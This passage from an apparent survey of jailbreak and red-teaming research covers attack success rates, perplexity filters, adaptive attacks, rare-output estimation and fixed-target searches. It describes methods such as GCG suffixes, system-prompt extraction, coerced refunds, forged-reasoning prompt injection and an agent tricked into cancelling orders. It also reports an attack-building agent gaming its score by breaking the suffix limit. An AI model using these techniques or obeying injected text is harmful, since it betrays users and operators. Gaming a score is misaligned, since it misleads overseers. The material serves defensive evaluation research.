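R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool every 50 rounds to keep the inputs varied. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but lacks this defence. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests, and includes Llama 2 as a model known for refusing.

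| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2's protection against GCG carried over well to AutoDAN but only slightly to PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request in ordinary language. As a result, R2D2 appears much more robust than Llama 2 when tested only with GCG, but less robust when tested only with TAP.

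The contrast is sharper on the 200 standard requests, which come without background material or copyrighted text. GCG never succeeded against R2D2 on these, so by the 3/n rule its success rate on similar requests is probably below 1.5%. TAP succeeded on 76.5% of the same 200, so R2D2 was vulnerable on at least that share.

Against R2D2, GCG succeeded less often than plain requests, at 5.5% versus 14.2%. Most of the difference came from requests with background material, where the plain version succeeded 48% of the time and GCG 21%. R2D2's training had paired meaningless suffixes with refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse requests that contain one. If so, part of its apparent robustness to GCG came from detecting the attack.

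Some of the improvement over Zephyr may also come from ordinary refusal training. Zephyr answered 83% of the standard requests without any attack, and R2D2 answered 1%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained to refuse the same requests without suffixes, so it can't show how much the GCG search contributed. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers may need to train against several different kinds of attack. The loss in general ability was modest. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat model built on the same base.

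### What the threat model allows

A success rate also depends on which inputs are allowed. If a developer blocks some inputs, the set A shrinks, and V either falls or stays the same. GCG's gibberish suffixes are an obvious thing to block.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argue that an attacker has no reason to make a chat message look innocent, because nobody reads it before the model does. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, and set the limit at 513,000 model evaluations. They regard robustness to an attacker who knows everything about the model and its defences as too strict a standard for many purposes, and consider an attacker who can't see the weights or the filters more realistic.

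They then tested a filter that reads the message after all. It rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest among AdvBench's plain requests, and it caught almost every GCG prompt on five models. To give the attacker a fair chance, they added perplexity to GCG's objective:

(1 − α) · (token-forcing loss) + α · (perplexity loss)

GCG's success rate fell quickly as α increased. At α = 0.1, the prompts nearly always passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed a stricter version that checks ten tokens at a time. Jain and colleagues concluded that even an attacker who knew exactly how such a filter worked could struggle to evade it, at least with the search methods of the time. The stricter filter also rejected about 9% of ordinary prompts.

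Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reached the opposite conclusion about attackers. Their filter counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. For a window of W tokens, the perplexity is:

PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) · 1/P(w₃ | w₂) · … · 1/P(w_W | w_{W−1})]^(1/(W−1))

Suppose "whisk" follows "please" once in 100 times, and "seven" follows "whisk" once in a million. The perplexity of "please whisk seven" is the square root of 100 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. The filter rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any eight-token window exceeds 38,276, a limit chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

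This filter stopped the original versions of GCG and of the template-based random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted both attacks by restricting them to token swaps that would pass the filter. The table shows average success rates over ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
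| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

The two adapted searches lost little of their success rate, and both still succeeded more often than PAIR, whose prompts are readable by design. Boreiko and colleagues say that the low attack success rates that Jain and colleagues reported created a false sense of security.

The adapted attacks did better probably partly because they discard forbidden swaps and leave the objective unchanged, whereas adding perplexity to the objective makes the search trade low perplexity against producing the target string. But they were also tested against a far more permissive filter, which rejects one ordinary text in 1,000, while the filter of Jain and colleagues rejects almost one ordinary prompt in ten. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible, and each holds for the inputs its own filter allows.

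The threat model should also specify the model's settings. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state. They then sent the same jailbreaks to those models after adding a system prompt that described a personality, such as a conscientious one. The system prompts had nothing to do with safety, and plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of these prompts.

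The jailbreaks, however, gave very different results. The random search attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% with the conscientious personality. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher success rate than the default. Success rates also fell in some cases, with AutoDAN's on Llama-3.1-8B dropping from 54% to as low as 2%. In a further test, 15 user-shared role prompts changed a default success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

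The increases are stronger evidence than the decreases, because an increase shows that the model has a weakness in that setting, while a decrease may only mean that a jailbreak made for the default state doesn't transfer. Park and colleagues didn't repeat the search with each personality in place. The 2% figure was also a poor estimate of what the attack could do to Llama-2-7B. Boreiko and colleagues reached 82% on that model with their own version of the attack, although they used different requests.

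### Attacks built for the defence, and skilled people

Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 of them, most with success rates above 90%. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, because they had tested on old jailbreak prompts or on general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

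Designing an attack for each new defence takes expert time, and *Claudini* suggests automating this work. Its proposed minimum standard for a credible defence is that it survives attacks an AI agent develops against it. It also asks researchers who publish new attacks to compare them with older methods tuned by an agent, because the older methods look weak at their default settings.

Part of the evidence for this standard comes from an experiment with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers gave it 40 dangerous requests that the agent had not seen during development. The best published attack got the model to classify 47.5% of them as safe, and the agent's best attack reached 80%. Both attacks targeted the same model, so the first figure was a looser lower bound on its vulnerability.

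Such an agent also has to be kept within the threat model. Late in one run, it began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random seeds and starting from the best suffix of the previous attempt. These tricks greatly improved its training score but not its results on new requests.

People could still break a defence that passes this test. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of old attacks succeeded in none. Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, a defence that marks trusted text with special symbols, and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text.

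Automated search also did well against these two defences. A genetic search in which a language model proposed the changes succeeded more than 95% of the time on both, while old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless say that experts routinely outperform automated attacks. They think gradient methods such as GCG are still unreliable on language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. The competition doesn't compare people and programs at equal effort, because 500 people can try many more ideas than one person.

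Boreiko and colleagues point out that manual testing has missed many unnatural inputs that automated attacks find. In HarmBench, a collection of human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 0.8% of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, while GCG succeeded on 32.5%. However, the collection was fixed, so its score doesn't measure how well its writers could have done after seeing the model's replies.

### Success at a given cost

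Researchers disagree about whether a test should limit how much computation the attacker can use. Jain and colleagues observe that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. They think a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is valuable even if it can be beaten. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence which a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption is.

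Reporting success at several budgets serves both purposes, as Hughes and colleagues did for repeated sampling with 100 and 10,000 attempts per request.

The number of attempts is a poor measure for comparing methods, since one attempt might involve a single reply or a long search. Boreiko and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations needed to produce each jailbreak, including those of any attacker model. Random search with a template had the highest success rate by this measure and also needed the least computation.

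The unit also matters when comparing models of different sizes. HarmBench found that larger models were no harder to break. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 37.5% against the 70-billion-parameter version. But each evaluation of the larger model takes about ten times as much computation, so an attacker with a fixed compute budget could run far fewer steps. The larger model might then look more robust even if it would break after the same number of steps as the smaller one.

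A model that reasons before it answers requires more computation from the defender. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) cites two earlier studies in which using more computation when answering improved resistance to jailbreaks. Reports of an attack's success rate against a reasoning model should therefore state the model's reasoning setting.

If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, a longer run would probably break more requests. If it has levelled off, the attack may have reached its own limit. GCG never achieved a low loss against R2D2, but TAP broke most of the same requests, so GCG's failure did not show that the model had no weaknesses left to find.

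### How often a failure will happen

All these attacks ask whether a bad output can happen. A developer may also want to know how often it will happen in use, which depends on the inputs that people send. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, M(x) the model's output and C a test that returns 1 for a bad output. The quantity of interest is:

P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is drawn from D

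If P is above zero, at least one bad input exists. But finding a bad input shows that P is above zero only if D can produce that input, and even then P could be one in a billion. A model with that P would pass almost any ordinary test, then fail about once a day if it received a billion inputs from D daily.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate such small probabilities. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use these estimates to prevent rare but catastrophic behaviour. They tested very small language models, with one, two or four layers, on random inputs such as strings of English words. An arbitrary token stood in for the bad output, and the task was to estimate how often the model would rank it first.

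The experiment used tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs gave the true values, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With so few runs, simple counting would nearly always return zero, whether the true probability was one in a million or one in a billion.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing inputs from a different distribution, q, under which the rare output is common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose the cooking assistant mentions pancakes only when a certain word appears, and that word appears in one message in a million. If the sampler puts the word in half of its messages, half of them succeed. Each success has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. Averaging the weights over all the samples,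 with failures counted as zero, gives the correct answer of one in a million.

One of the samplers borrows from GCG. It picks a position in the input, uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would favour the target, and proposes one. GCG would test many replacements and keep the best, because it needs only one good input. The sampler instead chooses at random, with better tokens more likely, and sometimes rejects the change. These rules make it visit each input in a known proportion:

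q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(score of the target token on x / T)

The setting T controls how strongly the sampler favours inputs with high scores. A search that doesn't sample inputs in known proportions could find many bad inputs and still not show how common they are.

This sampler worked best on the larger of the small models, and a simpler one that treats each position separately worked best on the smaller ones. Both beat methods that estimate the probability without finding a bad input. One of those methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It recombines the parts in all n² ways and counts how many combinations would produce the target. With 65,000 inputs, this gives more than four billion artificial samples, but the estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently.

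Methods like QLD could still be useful when the search is too hard. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input irreversibly. Nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. An importance sampler would find no such input and estimate the probability as zero, just as a jailbreak search can fail on a model that still has a weakness.

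This happens in practice too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that samplers which search over inputs often estimate the rarest tokens' probabilities as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unavailable in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu instead search the space of activations in stages. At each stage, their method discards the lowest-scoring samples, copies the rest and varies the copies. If a tenth of the samples pass each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The method had less bias than QLD and did better on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD could do better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, because it tends to overestimate, and a developer might reasonably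 prefer an overestimate when the failure would be catastrophic.

All of this is still far from a chat model. ARC acknowledges that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token, whereas the behaviours people worry about take many tokens. It also acknowledges that real messages aren't strings of independent tokens.

Jones and colleagues work with real chat models and longer outputs. They call the chance that a query gets a bad reply its elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest such probability among many more queries than they have tested.

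In most of their experiments, the bad reply is one specific text, so its probability p is the quantity behind the token-forcing loss, L = −log p. They convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p) = −log L

They found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries divides the lowest loss by about the same factor. If the best query in 100 has a loss of 16 and the best in 1,000 has a loss of 8, the forecast is 4 for 10,000 queries and 2 for 100,000. A loss of 16 means a probability of about one in nine million, while a loss of 2 means 13.5%. A model could therefore look completely safe in a test with 100 queries even though a much larger set would include one that often works.

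To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

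A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a line through ten points can change a lot with a different sample of queries. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in real use. Jones and colleagues limit the misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model. An attacker who runs GCG isn't drawing queries from that distribution, and the suffix GCG finds could have a far higher elicitation probability than any of the 90,000 queries.

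## Whether a fixed target can reveal a new failure

The common view also holds that fixed-target attacks are poor at finding new kinds of failure. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone lists the harmful outputs before the search begins.
2. The search rewards an input only for bringing the model closer to one of those outputs.
3. A new failure is a harmful output that nobody listed.
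4. Nobody can therefore rely on the search to find a new failure.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about tests built on lists of requests, such as HarmBench. The paper argues that fixed lists of examples "cannot capture all real-world safety risks", and that extending a list to cover every risk takes a long time, especially when safety policies change often.

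A type of search that regularly found unlisted harms would refute the conclusion, but a single lucky find would not.

Premise 1 is true by definition, although an entry on the list can be narrow or broad. A search for "Whisk two eggs into the flour" succeeds only if the model outputs that exact sentence, while a search for anything toxic leaves the wording and the subject open. An entry as broad as "anything the developer would object to" would cover almost every harm, but the search would need a judge that could recognise all of them.

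Premise 2 describes how the search scores inputs, but people can also read everything else that a run produces. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) wanted Llama-2-7B-Chat to write extremely long replies, which would waste its operator's computing power. Their target string was "Hello There" repeated 24 times. The attack raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019. Once the model had left its usual chat format, it kept producing gibberish rather than simply repeating the greeting. The loss covered only the greetings, so most of what the model wrote lay outside the target, and the researchers noticed it because they were measuring length.

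Premise 3 is the weakest, because "new failure" can mean several things besides a new output.

### Four things that can be new

| What is new | Example with the cooking assistant | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The output | It cancels a customer's grocery order, which nobody had thought to test | Yes |
| The triggering input | It gives the pancake recipe when a row of punctuation marks follows the request | No, because the search may use any input |
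| The underlying cause | It mistakes anything laid out like a recipe card for its own notes | No, but the search doesn't identify causes |
| Occurrence in ordinary use | Customers who paste in a shopping list often get the pancake recipe by accident | No, but the search ignores how common an input is |

In each of the last three examples, the developer would learn something important even if the harmful output were the pancake recipe, which was on the list from the start.

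The argument that a fixed target cannot reveal a new failure holds only for new outputs. It is weakest for new triggers, because the search can try inputs that no person would think of. Finding the cause of a failure takes further experiments, but a successful input gives researchers something to experiment on.

### Leaving the output partly open

An auditor can specify what kind of output to look for without writing it down. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, the search method that later did poorly against Vicuna, for this purpose. ARCA can search for a prompt x and an output o together:

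maximise φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

The function φ scores how well the pair fits the behaviour of interest. The second term, weighted by λ, is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed, and it pushes the search towards outputs that the model would produce after the prompt. In a search for replies in the wrong language, for example, φ can be the sum of two scores, one for how French the prompt is and one for how English the output is. ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output, until the pair scores well and the output is the model's own continuation of the prompt.

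Jones and colleagues tested two models without safety training, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. ARCA often found French and German fragments that GPT-2 continued in English. It also found hundreds of prompts that made GPT-2 write toxic statements about celebrities. When AutoPrompt searched for non-toxic prompts with toxic continuations, it never found a pair that met the conditions. Its gradient estimate left out the probability of each output token given the tokens before it, which matters when the search can change the output.

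ARCA found statements that nobody had written down beforehand, but the kind of harm was not new, since toxicity was part of the objective. This weakens the argument without refuting it, because a looser target lets the search find new examples of a kind of harm that was already specified.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues fixed the output and still found errors they hadn't specified. They used the names of the 100 serving US senators as target strings and searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with each name. With no restriction on the prompt, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. The names are harmless outputs, but some of the prompts revealed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held the office. These failures depend on the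 combination of prompt and output, but premise 3 covers only the output.

The search would have accepted a true association just as readily, so people had to work out which pairs were errors. Many of the raw prompts were gibberish, so the researchers added a term that favoured natural text and made some prompts begin with a phrase they had chosen, such as "She said". When they used a neural network to measure toxicity, the search found harmless text that the network scored as toxic. They replaced the network with a simpler score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

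Jones and colleagues describe ARCA as an addition to existing methods, none of which can reliably find every kind of failure alone. They leave open how to audit for failures that can't be expressed as a single prompt and output, or with a single objective. One example might be a cooking assistant that steers customers towards one brand of flour over several weeks, because each reply would look innocent on its own.

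### Giving the optimiser other goals

Early work on GCG concentrated on harmful speech, but the optimiser can pursue almost any output that a program can score. Geiping and colleagues used it on several other goals, mostly against Llama-2-7B-Chat:

- **Revealing the system prompt.** The developer's instructions told the model never to repeat them. The researchers optimised one input over many different system prompts, so the target string changed with each example. On system prompts that the search hadn't used, the best example they show recovered about 90% of the text.
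- **Promising a refund.** They set up a chatbot for an imaginary car dealer with repeated instructions never to give refunds. An input with 64 optimised tokens made it offer one every time.
- **Ending the conversation.** Inputs of 16 tokens made the model stop immediately, whatever the user had written before. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could interrupt an agent in the middle of a task.

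These attacks show that researchers chose the narrow range of harms in early tests, and that others could easily change it. They don't show that the optimiser can choose the harms itself, because Geiping and colleagues thought of each goal first. They based the refund test loosely on something that had recently happened with a real chatbot.

A badly specified objective can also produce an output that nobody expected. In one test, Geiping and colleagues tried to stop refusals by lowering the probability of a list of refusal phrases. Llama-2 began to refuse in mock-Shakespearean English, which avoided every phrase on the list. The output was new, but the fault was in the objective, because the model still declined to help.

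Geiping and colleagues learned more when they reversed the usual goal and searched for inputs that would make Llama-2 refuse whatever came before them. These inputs were full of words about bombs, weapons and other specific dangers. The researchers take this as a clue to what Meta concentrated on in the model's safety training, whose data were not public.

### Unexpected triggers

Fixed-target attacks can find new triggers, which is the clearest objection to the claim that they discover nothing. Before GCG, few people would have guessed that a line of apparent nonsense could make a chat model answer almost any request. Researchers also used the suffixes in the work described earlier on refusal, attention and shallow safety training.

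Geiping and colleagues looked for recurring strategies in their optimised inputs. Some matched tricks that people had already found by hand, such as switching languages or imitating another style of text. Others were new to the researchers, including one they call "role hacking". It blurs the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply, so the model continues the user's text as if it were its own.

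Inferring a strategy from a strange string is risky, and the researchers tested their interpretation by restricting the tokens the search could use. Many of the inputs resembled computer code. When they removed code-like tokens, extracting system prompts became harder but remained possible. An attack made only of non-alphabetic characters worked about as well as the usual kind. Imitating code therefore helps some attacks but can't be the whole explanation.

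Geiping and colleagues also counted which tokens appeared most often across all their attacks on Llama-2. Several were glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text. The researchers believed they were the first to find such tokens in Llama's vocabulary, and they found them through attacks that had other goals. The optimiser had selected the tokens because they lowered the loss, but people had to count them and recognise what they were.

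They could recognise the glitch tokens because Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) had found some in GPT-2 and GPT-3 a year earlier, also while working on a fixed-target search. Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a method to find prompts that lead to a chosen completion. The method relies on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings, so they grouped the tokens by embedding and looked up the one nearest the centre of each group. The same few odd strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT repeated back as "distribute".

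Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. After further checks with ChatGPT, they had 374 problem tokens and classed about 133 of them as "truly weird". GPT-3 responded to some of these with evasions, unrelated words or insults, and told one user "You are a banana." For some tokens, the answer changed between attempts even at temperature 0, which should prevent this.

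Nobody had listed any of this behaviour, so both the output and the trigger were new. But it is weak evidence against the argument, because the search didn't find it. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the tokens while studying the embeddings that the search depended on, and investigated them because they looked strange. They might never have looked without the project, but the optimiser wasn't designed to flag them.

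### A trained attacker and the cause behind its attack

Better evidence comes from an attacker that had fixed goals and a great deal of practice. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections and other attacks. GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that it trained against defending models that were learning at the same time. Each round of training has four main steps:

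1. The program chooses a task for the defender, a goal for the attacker and the place where the attacker may insert text. The goal might be to make the defender send private data to an outsider, and the place might be a web page that the defender will read.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits one attack.
3. The program rejects attacks that break the rules, then checks whether the attacker's goal was met and whether the defender completed its own task.
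4. Both models learn from their rewards.

OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote simple orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the models defending against it treated the planted text as their own conclusions. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and they credit another group with finding it at about the same time.

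The trigger was new, but the outputs were all on the list, since the program had set leaking data as a goal. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise developed 65 new or revised attack procedures using AdvBench requests from 2023, and found that strong attacks often came from new combinations of known techniques.

GPT-Red's success doesn't explain why the imitation works. The other group, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, designed the same kind of attack to test an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They suspected that a model identifies who wrote a text by its style and gives little weight to the markers that label its source. If so, a model that relies on its own reasoning would also rely on a stranger's text that sounded like that reasoning.

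For each harmful request, the researchers had another model write forged reasoning, which they submitted once, without repeated search. The attack succeeded on an average of 60% of requests across six OpenAI models, which had answered at most 4% when asked plainly. The forged reasoning worked about as well with absurd justifications as with plausible ones, so its success can't have depended on the quality of the argument. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the target model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

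Ye and colleagues also looked for this confusion inside the models. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for different sources, then trained a simple classifier to identify the source from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. The classifier assigned an average probability of 85% that the model's reasoning was reasoning, both when the markers were correct and when the researchers marked the whole conversation as a user's message.

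The same cause seems to explain other prompt injections. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion about the source to 70% where it showed the most. The new finding is therefore a general weakness in how models keep track of who is speaking, and forging a model's reasoning is one of several ways to exploit it.

GPT-Red found almost the same attack as Ye and colleagues, but only the researchers explained it. To do so, they had to build controlled versions of the text and measure the model's internal states, and GPT-Red was not rewarded for doing either. Fixed-target search can find a new trigger and sometimes a clue to the cause, but other experiments are needed to establish the cause.

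### How much of the discovery is due to people

In every case here, people still made the important choices. They set GPT-Red's goals, chose ARCA's scoring functions and recognised which results were surprising. Defenders of the original argument can point to this, but it bears more on who deserves the credit than on whether the attacks are useful. A search that finds odd inputs can help researchers learn about a model even if they have to interpret the results themselves.

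The reply matters more if the search is meant to run with little supervision, because the search can keep succeeding with one old trick. The attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained against a single defender often converged on a few strategies, like the trained generators described earlier. The researchers got more variety by training attackers against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In an early test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed on others.

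Some apparent discoveries are faults in the test. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned emojis and other Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the rule counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such ambiguous cases were common. An unsupervised search could report many such failures, and someone would have to read them to find out that the model had done nothing wrong.

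GPT-Red, a trained attacker, succeeded in more scenarios than the human participants on tasks from a public prompt-injection competition. Those tasks had preset goals, so they tested how well an attacker could find triggers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### Whether the input would ever occur

Another objection is that a failure found by optimisation may never happen in practice. Users are extremely unlikely to type one of GCG's suffixes by accident, so a developer who wants to know what will go wrong in ordinary use might reasonably ignore such failures.

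Hu and colleagues propose a way to measure how close an attack's prompts are to real messages. They train a small language model on messages that people sent to ChatGPT, then compare the perplexity of real messages with that of the attack prompts:

fidelity = perplexity of real messages / perplexity of attack prompts

If real messages have a perplexity of 40 and the attack prompts have a perplexity of 400, the fidelity is 40/400, or 0.1. They average this ratio over the categories of harm in the test. They found that a search with a fixed budget has to trade fidelity against success, and they suggest giving fidelity more weight when estimating how often a product will break its rules in real use.

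The measure can still mislead. A long role-play written to trick a model may be fluent enough to score well, even though no honest customer would send it, while a real customer's message may score badly because it is full of typos.

An unnatural input can also reveal a cause of failure that affects natural inputs. Forging a model's reasoning is deliberate, but people also paste one model's reasoning into a conversation with another without intending an attack. If models identify reasoning by its style, as Ye and colleagues found, they might give this pasted text too much authority. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, so the possibility still needs to be tested.

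Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder, has taken the distinction between deliberate and accidental failures seriously. In 2025, its call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. The first area listed was "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", where the funder was especially interested in inputs that might arise naturally while an agent is in use.

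Open Philanthropy's detailed guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), required work in this area to focus on competent violations, in which a model effectively pursues a goal that it shouldn't. An example is a cooking assistant that keeps finding new ways to order from a particular shop after the customer has said no, as opposed to one that mistakes salt for sugar. Open Philanthropy expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved, and so considered them less important to study.

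It also gave priority to inputs that cause harm by accident over inputs containing harmful instructions, and described this as a greater interest in safety than in security. A suffix that makes a chat model answer one forbidden question would have suited these preferences poorly, because the user asks for the harm and the model only has to reply once.

Despite this preference, Open Philanthropy's programme still supported attacks. It accepted work on models that follow harmful instructions, provided they did so competently, and invited harder and more realistic tests of that kind. Open Philanthropy argued that both sorts of failure show how well developers can make a model follow rules. In its main call, it described adversarial testing as necessary to make catastrophic failures unlikely.

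Open Philanthropy also said that searching over inputs might not be enough, because some misbehaviour could be rare and hard to find before a model is released, then become common afterwards. For example, the cooking assistant might misbehave only when connected to a real payment system, which none of its tests include. The call therefore asked for ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a model's activations, a problem ARC has studied in small models.

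Harmful instructions are worth studying because attackers choose their inputs. An attacker can search for an input that rarely occurs by accident, and an agent that reads web pages or email gives strangers a way to deliver it. Ye and colleagues cite an attack in which an emailed invitation let an attacker find a person's location, steal data and turn on a boiler. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red pretended to be a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also achieved its other two goals, getting the agent to order a costly new item for sale at the same price and to cancel another customer's order.

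A security team could have listed these harms, such as theft and fraud, in advance. The developer still needs to know which inputs cause them, and can use that knowledge to train a more resistant model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a test using forged reasoning, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no such training. GPT-Red also generated the attacks for that test, so the result is weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker using different methods.

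## Searching for failures that no one has listed

A search with a looser target can accept harmful outputs that nobody wrote down, but success becomes harder for a program to recognise. The table shows five targets for the cooking assistant, from strictest to loosest.

| Target | Example | What recognises a failure |
|---|---|---|
| An exact string | "Whisk two eggs into the flour" | A program that compares tokens |
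| A listed request | Explain how to make pancakes | A judge that checks the reply against the request |
| A written rubric | The reply supports the myth that searing meat seals in its juices | A judge that applies the rubric |
| A broad principle | The assistant should not insult customers | A classifier or scoring model trained on examples |
| No stated target | Whatever is wrong with the assistant | A person, or an AI agent that has to form its own suspicions |

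Someone still names the failure beforehand in every row but the last. ARCA's search for toxic statements comes close to the fourth row.

### Questions written by a language model

Work on broad targets predates GCG. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to flag the offensive replies. They wanted ordinary questions because, unlike the gibberish from gradient searches, these show what real users may encounter.

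*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* first generated questions without optimisation. It gave a language model, the question writer, the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let the model continue until it had written 500,000 different questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from the chatbot being tested. Training the question writer with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", and most of the successes came from variations on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Milder training, which kept the question writer closer to its original behaviour, produced questions about as varied and effective as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot.

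The classifier recognised only offensive language. To find other harms, such as the chatbot giving out real people's phone numbers as its own, Perez and colleagues had to write a new prompt for the question writer. This usually took a few minutes, so a developer could cover many harms, but only those that someone had thought of.

Perez and colleagues learned more by reading the failures in groups than the classifier could tell them. They found that the chatbot repeated discriminatory jokes from its training data and insulted users. Earlier manual testing had missed some of the patterns. They advise looking at small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a problem that is rare among generated questions may be common in real use. They don't promise that the method will find every serious oversight, and their summary describes it as one tool among many.

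### Defining the failure after seeing the outputs

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object to starting with a classifier. They argue that if a program can already recognise a failure, the developer could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, and the search adds little. This goes a bit too far, since a search also shows which inputs cause the failure. But neither the filter nor the search will catch failures that the classifier misses.

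Their method has three stages. In the first, "explore", the researchers collect a varied sample of the model's ordinary outputs. In the second, "establish", people label the sample and the researchers train a classifier on the labels. In the third, "exploit", the researchers train another model to write prompts that make the original model produce outputs the classifier counts as failures.

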